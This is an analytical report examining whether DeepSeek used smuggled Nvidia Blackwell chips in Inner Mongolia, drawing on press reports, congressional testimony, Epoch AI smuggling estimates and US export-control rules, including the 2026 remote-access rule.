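The earliest opportunity came the day after the first story, when Peters appeared before a House subcommittee. Its chairman, Huizenga, opened the hearing by saying Reuters had reported that DeepSeek used "illegally smuggled" chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). The official had not said the chips were smuggled. In written testimony, Peters (2026) mentioned recent AI chip smuggling cases in Texas and Florida but not DeepSeek, though he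 may well have finished the text before Reuters published its story.

Huizenga then asked Peters about smuggling and referred to the DeepSeek report. Peters replied that smuggling was happening and was "among our top enforcement priorities", Alper reported for Reuters. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, quoted a similar answer. Peters neither endorsed the claim about DeepSeek nor cast doubt on it. One would expect roughly the same answer from an enforcement chief who was investigating DeepSeek as from one who knew nothing about the matter.

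In April, Lutnick told a Senate committee that the United States was not selling Blackwells to China. When Senator Jeanne Shaheen mentioned intelligence that top-quality American chips were going there, he answered, "They have not bought any as of today", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). He was talking about authorised sales, so his answer does not rule out that DeepSeek obtained Blackwells another way. BIS did not comment on DeepSeek when Reuters asked about the Entity List in June. In July, Huizenga pressed Kessler about BIS guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwells they had obtained through loopholes, but the account by Legis1, a political news service, does not mention DeepSeek.

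### The case for trusting the claim, and the case for caution

In February 2026 it was reasonable to think DeepSeek had probably used Blackwells, but not to treat this as established. A senior official can see intelligence that reporters cannot. This official gave specific details, including the chip generation and the region, and admitted some uncertainty about the location. Reuters presumably knew who the official was and thought them worth quoting. The claim also fitted The Information's earlier report, and Reuters's sources had said in 2025 that DeepSeek obtained H100s after the ban.

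Specific details can still be wrong, and some may have come from earlier reporting or general knowledge about DeepSeek's data centres. The unnamed official also had less to lose from a mistake than Kratsios did. Above all, the official showed Reuters's readers no evidence, so they had to trust the judgement of someone they could not identify.

Nvidia's responses offer little help in judging the claim. It denied the H100 claim in June 2025. In December it called smuggling far-fetched but added that "we pursue any tip we receive", according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. In February it declined to comment. The company may have become less sure, or it may have decided that replying to every allegation kept the story in the news.

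The official spoke during a dispute over whether to sell H200s to China, so politics is another reason for caution. Opponents of the sales could use the claim to argue that Chinese companies would break any conditions attached to them. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters in the same story that the claim showed "why exporting any AI chips to China is so dangerous". But it is not obvious that the official wanted to block the sales, since the official declined an opportunity to say that DeepSeek should not get H200s. The remark that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China" reads more like a defence of the administration's own policy. Even if the official did have a political motive, the claim could still be true, as politically motivated leaks often are.

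## Where were the chips said to be, and how could they have got there?

The official said the chips were in Inner Mongolia but would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek has since advertised for people to build and run data centres in the region, but no public source shows Blackwell chips at a DeepSeek site there. The most detailed account of how the chips could have reached China is a December 2025 story in The Information, which described smuggling through third countries. There is now strong evidence that smugglers have taken Blackwells into China, but almost none of it concerns DeepSeek.

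### DeepSeek's presence in Inner Mongolia

Reuters's paraphrase put the chips at "its data center in Inner Mongolia", which implies that DeepSeek already had one there in February 2026. The first good public evidence of any DeepSeek presence in the region came in April, when the company advertised jobs in Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometres from Beijing. The jobs ranged from planning and building a data centre to running it day to day, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026).

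In June, three researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, came across another DeepSeek advertisement, for a data-centre operations job in Inner Mongolia (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*). By August, DeepSeek's website was seeking electrical, cooling and civil engineers for large-scale construction, with posts in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*. TechNode reported that the listings mentioned sites from "megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses".

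At the end of July, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab. People familiar with the project expected part of it to be running by the end of 2027 or early 2028 (Oladimeji, 2026, *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*). DeepSeek had not announced the project, and it was unclear who would supply the chips (The Energy Mag, *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*). Data Center Map's directory entry, *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, lists the site as planned and its exact location as not public.

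DeepSeek cannot have trained a model at that campus before February 2026. If the official was right, DeepSeek must have had another facility in the region, perhaps its own smaller building or a hall rented from another company. The June advertisement is weak evidence of this, since companies usually recruit operations staff when they have equipment to run, but they may also recruit early.

The timing of the advertisements gives the official's claim some support. Xu (2026), in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, wrote that until recently he had assumed DeepSeek's data centres were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing. Xu follows the company closely, so the official seems to have known something a well-informed outsider did not, seven weeks before the hiring attracted attention. Neither Tom's Hardware nor The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips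 for AI training* mentioned a region of China when summarising The Information's story, so the official probably did not get the location from that story. But Inner Mongolia was also a fairly safe guess, because so many Chinese data centres are there.

Companies build data centres in Ulanqab because it has plentiful electricity and a cold climate. Chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat, which is cheaper to remove when the outside air is cold. Apple, Huawei and Alibaba had all invested heavily in the area before DeepSeek arrived, according to CnTechPost. The Chinese government also encourages building there through a national plan called Eastern Data, Western Compute, which aims to put computing capacity in the country's western regions, away from the crowded coast.

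### How large would the cluster be, and could anyone see it?

Several thousand Blackwells would fit in one large hall. Nvidia lists a maximum power of about 14.3 kilowatts for its DGX B200 server, which has eight Blackwell chips. The table adds a quarter to that figure, a rough assumption, to cover cooling, networking and electrical losses.

| Blackwell chips | Eight-chip servers | Maximum server power | With a quarter added |
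|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 250 | 3.6 megawatts | 4.5 megawatts |
| 4,000 | 500 | 7.2 megawatts | 8.9 megawatts |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 14.3 megawatts | 17.9 megawatts |

The middle row, 4,000 chips, is a reasonable reading of "several thousand". Even with only two servers per cabinet, that many chips would fill 250 cabinets. They would have about five times the computing power of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, with about twice as many chips, each about two and a half times as fast. They would still need less than 1% of the power planned for DeepSeek's Ulanqab campus.

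Such a cluster would be hard to notice from outside and harder to identify. The Chinese data-centre company VNET has a campus in Ulanqab whose computing equipment draws about 221 megawatts, 30 times as much as 4,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* bases that estimate partly on satellite images. Cooling equipment stands outdoors, so an analyst can estimate how much heat it removes and therefore how much power the chips use. But an analyst can't tell from a photograph of a roof what kind of chip is underneath. Epoch AI thinks the campus uses Huawei chips, and its estimates also rely on what it knows about chip supply and efficiency.

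A hall drawing 9 megawatts could be one room in a building on a campus like VNET's, with nothing outside to distinguish it. Anything the American government knew about the chips therefore probably came from an informant, an intercepted message or a shipping record, rather than from satellites alone.

### The route that The Information described

On 10 December 2025, The Information cited six people with knowledge of the matter who said DeepSeek had been developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells smuggled into China. According to them, the smugglers first sent the chips to data centres in countries that are allowed to buy them, then dismantled the servers and shipped the equipment to China in pieces.

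The Decoder's summary said the first data centres were in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers. It said dealers later took the hardware through customs under false pretences and rebuilt the servers in China. Tom's Hardware also named Southeast Asia in its summary and said shell companies made the purchases. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) referred only to "unspecified countries" and said the equipment left after clearing inspection by the companies that developed the servers.

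The inspection helps to hide the scheme. An inspector who visits a new data centre sees real servers, correctly installed, belonging to a customer who is allowed to have them. The seller then has a record of a lawful sale. Unless somebody comes back to count the servers again, their removal can go unnoticed.

Tom's Hardware and The Decoder both reported that the smugglers preferred servers with eight chips to Nvidia's racks of 72, because the servers are easier to move. A full rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. An eight-chip server weighs well over 100 kilograms, so 500 of them would weigh perhaps 70 tonnes and could fit in a handful of shipping containers. Tom's Hardware wrote that smugglers took the servers across the border in suitcases, which might work for individual parts but not for a whole server.

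The preference would have cost DeepSeek the full-speed links of a 72-chip rack, but its engineers had already trained V3 on eight-chip machines.

Six sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. But they were anonymous, and some may have heard the same account from one another. The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips, not that it had smuggled them. Tom's Hardware went further and described the company as "involved in a high-complexity smuggling ring". But DeepSeek could have bought the chips at the end of a chain of dealers, knowing little about how they had travelled.

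DeepSeek had a reason to want more chips. In a paper on its V3.2 model, released about a week before the story, it said it planned to catch up with the best models partly by "scaling up the pre-training compute", as Tom's Hardware noted. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, and it needs the most chips. DeepSeek did not specify in that statement which chips it meant to use.

### Nvidia's reply and its location software

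Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had not seen "any substantiation or received tips" of phantom data centres built to deceive it and its partners and then taken apart. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursued every tip.

In this statement, Nvidia was answering a question about one method of smuggling, and it did not say that DeepSeek had no Blackwells. A successful phantom data centre would produce little evidence, because its purpose is to satisfy Nvidia's inspectors. The statement is mainly a sign that nobody had yet brought the company hard evidence of the scheme.

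At about the same time, Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing a feature to track the location of Blackwells and later chips, according to The Decoder. *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek* (Alleyne, 2025) also mentioned it. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had "developed and deployed" a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

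Software can check a chip's location by timing messages between the chip and a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a reply that takes longer than it should from there is suspicious, although a congested network can cause the same delay.

The check works only if the chip's owner runs the software and connects the chip to the internet. A smuggler has good reason to avoid both, and a cluster can train a model without an outside connection. Missing reports might alert Nvidia if it expected all its customers to report. Any chips that DeepSeek was using by December 2025 had reached China before Nvidia deployed the software, so the software could not have stopped them on the way.

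### Cases in which Blackwells went missing or turned up in China

The American cases that were public in December 2025 mostly concerned older chips. Alleyne cited one involving more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, both from the Hopper generation. The later Super Micro indictment involved Blackwells. Prosecutors say the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that could not have used or stored them all, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, says the diversion of B200s in this case began in April 2025 and assumes that they made up about half of some 80,000 chips.

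These are allegations, and prosecutors specifically claim only that servers worth $510 million reached China, in April and May 2025. Still, the case makes "far-fetched" seem like the wrong word for the scheme in The Information's story, which is no more elaborate than the alleged use of relabelled dummy servers to fool auditors.

Another case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was once Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI thinks most of the missing 50,000 were Blackwells. Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. According to Mollman, he said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment. A supplier would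 see something similar with a phantom data centre. But chips missing from a count are not necessarily in China. Huang defended his earlier statements by saying he had believed that Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

The best public evidence of Blackwells inside China comes from loan documents. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged hardware in a Shanghai data centre as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. The hardware included a GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell chips, according to The Business Times' version of the story, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A second company described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, about the time of The Information's story.

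*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) says that Bloomberg's reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte declined to say who first bought it, and nobody has established how it got to China. The serial number proves that the rack exists but not where it is, so its reported location depends on what the borrowers told their lenders. The borrowers had little reason to lie about the location, since a lender might send someone to check.

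The Shanghai data centre has ties to Megaspeed's founder, and Shuoyao says its own dealings with Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The published findings do not connect the site to DeepSeek, and Shanghai is a long way from Inner Mongolia. But the case does answer Huang's earlier claim that these racks were too big to smuggle. If a whole rack can reach a Chinese data centre, smaller eight-chip servers can too.

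The chips came to light only because two companies needed loans. A business that buys smuggled hardware with its own money leaves no loan filing. This may be why no comparable documents have appeared about DeepSeek, which was founded with a hedge fund's money.

### How many chips have smugglers taken into China?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power, and a B200 counts as about two and a half. The smuggled chips would provide roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

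Epoch AI combined two methods to reach the estimate. The first starts with indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false reports and for chips that never arrived in China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a middle estimate of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the likely number of black-market dealers in China by the likely number of chips each one sold, which gave a middle estimate of about 700,000.

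The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate is its allowance for undetected smuggling. Its middle guess is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of smuggled chips, so it multiplies the known number by about four. If they find 80%, the multiplier would be only 1.25. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they use some of the same cases. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower but overlap with Epoch AI's.

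Trade statistics also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, but a gap this large is what one would expect if exporters were hiding shipments from the Malaysian authorities. They would have less need to hide them from China, where selling chips that America restricts is not a crime.

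Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, roughly half of them Blackwells. DeepSeek's supposed 4,000 would be about 3% of those Blackwells. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were on sale in China between April and July 2025, and that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after and the most widely available. Orders of several thousand chips were unusual but not unheard of. One broker arranged 2,400 for a Chinese appliance company, an order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation.

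So DeepSeek could probably have bought several thousand Blackwells in China without organising any smuggling itself. This makes the official's claim more believable than if Blackwells were almost impossible to find there. But any other Chinese company with money and a need for chips could probably have done the same, and none of the cases Epoch AI lists identifies DeepSeek as the buyer.

### What Huang told the Senate

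On 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether he believed that Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang replied, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News's *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (2026).

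Huang said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. "Along the path there are sources of leakages," he said. He said Nvidia had complied with the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. His account of the leaks suits Nvidia, because it places them after the company's own sales. It also fits the Super Micro case, in which the accused worked for a server maker.

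The admission is credible because it went against Nvidia's interest. The company had spent years arguing that there was little sign of diversion, and senators were already considering tighter controls. But Huang gave Scott no figures and mentioned neither Blackwell nor DeepSeek. He also had reason to concede what Bloomberg had reported about Shanghai six days earlier, so his answer may reflect that report rather than anything Nvidia had found.

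Scott had also complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). DeepSeek could have used Blackwells that way without moving any servers across a border, but both the official and The Information's sources would then have been wrong about the chips being in Inner Mongolia.

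## Would it have broken US export controls?

If DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, somebody almost certainly broke US law, because sending those chips to China requires a licence and the government says it has allowed no such sales. Whether DeepSeek itself broke the law depends largely on what it knew. If the chips were in another country and DeepSeek used them over a network, there may have been no violation. The official said only that the chips were "likely" in Inner Mongolia, so "could represent" a violation was about the right wording.

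### Which chips the rules cover

BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) classify AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled category, as do some chips with a lower TPP that fit a lot of computing power into a small area.

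A B200 can do about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000, more than seven times the threshold. (Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip some of the calculations.) The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of about 15,800. When BIS opened a route for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it set the upper limit at 21,000, well below the TPP of any of the main Blackwell chips.

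Many Blackwells never enter the United States, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them and other firms build the servers in Asia. The US claims control over them anyway because their makers use American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, applied this principle to chips going anywhere in the world. BIS kept that part when it scrapped most of the rule in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

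### When someone needs a licence

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A transfer within a country is a change in an item's user or use without the item crossing a border. If an American company ships a server to Malaysia, that is an export. If a dealer then sends it on to China, that is a re-export, and if a second dealer sells it to DeepSeek there, that is a transfer. Each can need its own licence, and a lawful first sale doesn't make the later transactions lawful.

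In February 2026, any shipment of Blackwell chips to China needed a licence. Under a requirement dating from November 2023, a licence was also needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. This second requirement applied wherever the buyer itself was located, as BIS explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

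### What the parties have to know

Someone who ships a chip without a required licence can face a civil penalty even if they didn't know they needed one. Another law firm briefing, Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, describes this as strict liability. A criminal conviction is harder to get, because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person broke the law wilfully.

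A separate rule, General Prohibition Ten, covers people who handle a chip after an illegal shipment. They may not buy, store, use, move, conceal or finance an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that a violation has occurred. Investigators can infer knowledge when someone ignores obvious facts or deliberately avoids learning them, for example when a buyer avoids asking where a server came from.

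The EAR do not forbid possession as such, but a company that knowingly stores and uses illegally exported chips breaks General Prohibition Ten even if it had no part in shipping them. This helps explain why the official stressed DeepSeek's possession of the chips in the early Reuters text.

The table applies these rules, as they stood in February 2026, to four ways in which DeepSeek could have used Blackwells.

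| Situation | Licence required? | Who might have broken the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers took the chips to Inner Mongolia | Yes | The shipper, and DeepSeek if it knew |
| A foreign subsidiary bought them and kept them abroad | Yes, according to BIS, though some officials feared a gap | Mainly the seller |
| The subsidiary later moved them to China | Yes, for the move | The subsidiary, and DeepSeek if it took part or knew |
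| DeepSeek rented them abroad by remote access | Generally no | Usually nobody |

### Chips smuggled into Inner Mongolia

If a server maker sold Blackwells to a front company in Southeast Asia, which then sent them to China, roughly as The Information described, the server maker might have done nothing wrong. In 2025, for example, BIS was not enforcing any general licence requirement for sales to Malaysia. The server maker would have broken the rules if it knew the servers were going to China or ignored good reason to suspect it. It might also have broken them unwittingly if the front company secretly had a Chinese parent.

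The case against whoever sent the servers on to China would be much simpler. Sending them was a re-export without a licence, and for a civil penalty the government would only have to show that it happened.

The government would have to prove that DeepSeek knew of the violation, which would probably be easy once it had proved that the chips were there. DeepSeek's engineers had written that regulatory constraints limited the size of their cluster, and the ban on selling Blackwells to China was reported worldwide. Engineers also need to know which chip they are using to write efficient software for it. The company could hardly argue that it thought someone had a licence, unless a supplier had shown it a convincing forgery. If DeepSeek had ordered the chips specially or helped plan the route, it might also be liable for causing or assisting the illegal shipment, but the official would not say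 how it got them.

The hard part would be proving that DeepSeek had Blackwells in China. Investigators would want serial numbers, payment records, shipping documents or a witness, but they can't search a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Even if they proved it, the case might have little direct effect on a Chinese company that keeps its people and money out of reach of American courts.

### What "we're not shipping Blackwells to China" shows

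The official's statement of US policy helps with only one step of a legal case. If the government had licensed no Blackwells for China, then any Blackwell there arrived without permission, and proof of a chip's location would also be good evidence that someone had broken the rules. The statement does not show that a particular company has the chips.

The statement also concerns only shipments to China, so it would still be true if DeepSeek had trained its model on Blackwells in Malaysia. Reuters's later wording, "appears to violate", is reasonable only if the cluster was definitely in mainland China.

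### Chips that a foreign subsidiary bought

A Chinese company might instead set up a subsidiary in Singapore and have it buy Blackwells for a data centre in Malaysia. On BIS's reading, the seller needed a licence because the buyer had a Chinese parent.

What the government would have to prove against the seller depends on the date of the sale. The 2023 version of the licence requirement applied only if the seller knew that the buyer was headquartered in China or had a Chinese parent. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a section of the EAR where, as Hogan Lovells points out, liability is strict, so a seller could be liable even if the buyer had hidden its owner. The subsidiary and its parent would be liable under General Prohibition Ten only if they knew that the seller needed a licence and didn't have one.

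No public source shows that DeepSeek bought Blackwells this way, although the State Department official alleged in June 2025 that it had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia.

If the subsidiary later sent the chips to China, it would need a licence for that shipment, however it had acquired them. Without one, the subsidiary would be the main violator, along with any dealer that arranged the shipment. The original seller would usually not be liable for it unless it knew of the plan when it sold the chips. DeepSeek's knowledge would be easier to prove than in a case with a long chain of dealers, because a company usually knows what its own subsidiary is shipping to it.

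### Did a gap let subsidiaries buy Blackwells legally?

For about a year, some exporters seem to have doubted whether sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence. The doubt arose from the January 2025 move, which the Biden administration made as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to require licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. By then, the parent-company requirement for chips like Blackwell appeared only in the section that the rule had rewritten, so an exporter could conclude that BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too.

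Weaker controlled chips had stayed in the old section. Read literally, the rules required a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia to have a licence for some weaker chips but not for the best ones. Nobody would have designed the rules that way, which supports BIS's view that the requirement was still in force. But exporters have to follow what agencies write and announce, and these announcements were confusing.

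On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The memo alleged that the administration's decisions had left Chinese companies free to acquire the most advanced chips. BIS published its guidance two days later, on a Sunday. Rosenbaum and Levitt called this "a rare weekend release" in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

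BIS said it had received questions about whether it still enforced the November 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips, and wrote, "The answer is yes." It explained that its policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule excluded sales for companies with headquarters or parents in China or the other listed countries.

This did not end the argument inside the administration. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that some officials feared companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy Blackwell servers legally through subsidiaries in most countries outside China. BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement continuously since 2023. Tech Times put the supposed gap at nearly 18 months, but May 2025 to May 2026 is about 12 months.

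Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved. A source told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. The article applies this figure to chips in its headline but to servers in its text. A server usually holds eight chips, so the estimate is very loose even if the source was well placed.

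BIS probably has the better argument about what the rules required, since it had never withdrawn the requirement for companies with Chinese parents. The other officials were probably right that some sellers had acted as if BIS had withdrawn it. BIS could strengthen its case by naming a seller it pursued over such a sale that year.

### What the dispute means for chips acquired before February 2026

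Nvidia began shipping Blackwells in large numbers only around the start of 2025, so most of the purchases that Chinese subsidiaries could have made before the official spoke fall within the disputed period. In BIS's view, the sellers needed licences for all of them. Tech Times wrote that companies could face liability going back to November 2023. A seller could argue that BIS's announcement had misled it, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that a company wilfully broke a rule when officials disagreed about whether the government was enforcing it.

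The guidance was more lenient towards companies that already had the chips. BIS wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise followed the EAR to stop using them. Hogan Lovells takes this to suggest that continued use would not breach General Prohibition Ten. The concession covers use, storage, disposal and servicing, but doesn't mention moving the chips to another country.

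The supposed gap would not help DeepSeek if its Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, because it concerned only buyers in countries where sales had needed no licence before the Diffusion Rule, and China was never one of them. An official could believe that Chinese subsidiaries had legally bought thousands of Blackwells in Malaysia and still say that DeepSeek's cluster in China was illegal. The gap matters more if the official was wrong about the location, because DeepSeek might then have been using chips that a Chinese company had bought abroad, at least plausibly within the law.

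### Chips rented abroad

Renting was the easiest way for a Chinese company to use Blackwells without breaking US rules. BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay where they are, so nobody exports them. A data centre in Malaysia that had lawfully acquired Blackwells could therefore rent them to DeepSeek, usually without either company needing a licence.

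Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that these opinions depended on particular facts and mainly addressed cloud providers' obligations, not their customers'. But BIS followed the same approach for years, and even people who wanted to stop the practice agreed it was legal. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored a bill to restrict it, complained that BIS had "no authority to require a license".

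There were exceptions. BIS warned in May 2025 that a chip supplier could need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The State Department official's allegation that DeepSeek had helped China's military would be relevant, but the government would also have to show what the supplier knew. The law is harder to apply to chips that a data centre bought specially for one Chinese customer. The parent-company requirement covers chips "for" such a company, and an aggressive prosecutor might argue that a data centre built around a single tenant had bought its chips for that tenant.

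If Moonshot rented the GB300s that it allegedly used in Thailand, that was not necessarily illegal either.

### How the law on remote access has changed

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access itself. It would not ban anything immediately, because BIS would first have to write rules to define which chips and customers were covered. The Senate had still not voted on it at the end of July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) confirmed that US rules did not generally stop data centres abroad from renting advanced chips to Chinese customers. In mid-November an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026),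 still described the bill only as having passed the House.

BIS then acted without waiting for the bill. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, took effect on 19 November. The rule controls renting through BIS's existing power over the chips, without redefining renting as an export. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. If a data centre starts to serve such customers later, that change of use also requires a licence.

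The threshold for a significant volume is a combined TPP of 12 million. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them, or about 42 eight-chip servers, would reach it. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 would have been more than twice the threshold, and 4,000 Blackwells would be about 12 times the threshold. Data centres can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between linked sites, because BIS counts those sites together. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so a Chinese retailer could still rent chips to suggest products to its customers.

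Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters, provided that monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Smugglers selling through a front company in Malaysia now have to get a licence for the first sale or lie to avoid needing one.

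The new licence requirement came nine months after the official spoke, and it can't make a rental illegal if the rental ended before the requirement began. But Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also used the rule to make "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Some past rentals may therefore be legally riskier than most lawyers thought in February 2026.

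## Did DeepSeek hide its use of American chips when it released V4?

DeepSeek hid it only in part. It did not say which chips it had trained V4 on, although it had named them for V3 and R1. But it referred openly to Nvidia hardware in V4's technical report and described training software written for Nvidia chips. The official had predicted that DeepSeek would claim to have trained V4 on Huawei's chips, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Huawei itself made a weaker version of that claim.

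### The release

Reuters reported on 23 February that V4 could come out "as soon as next week". DeepSeek released a preview two months later, on 24 April, and the official version of V4-Pro on 13 August, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash has 284 billion. DeepSeek trained each on at least 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as much text as it used for V3.

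The delay is poor evidence that the official was wrong, since "as soon as" gives only the earliest date. But it makes the other predictions harder to judge, because DeepSeek had two months to read them and change its plans. Falsely crediting Huawei would have been riskier once a US official had publicly predicted it. So even if DeepSeek didn't do what the official predicted, the official may have been right about its intentions in February.

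### What DeepSeek wrote about its chips

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the number of tokens V4-Pro processed before each adjustment of its weights (up to 94.4 million), the size of the adjustments, and how DeepSeek handled sudden jumps in the error. But the sections on training don't name the chips or say how many DeepSeek used. DeepSeek had disclosed both for V3.

The closest DeepSeek came was a reference to "our GPU cluster" in a passage on the later rounds of training. Elsewhere it referred to "NVIDIA GPUs and HUAWEI Ascend NPUs", Ascend being Huawei's line of AI chips. If DeepSeek used these terms consistently, its "GPU cluster" did not consist of Huawei chips, but many people call any AI chip a GPU.

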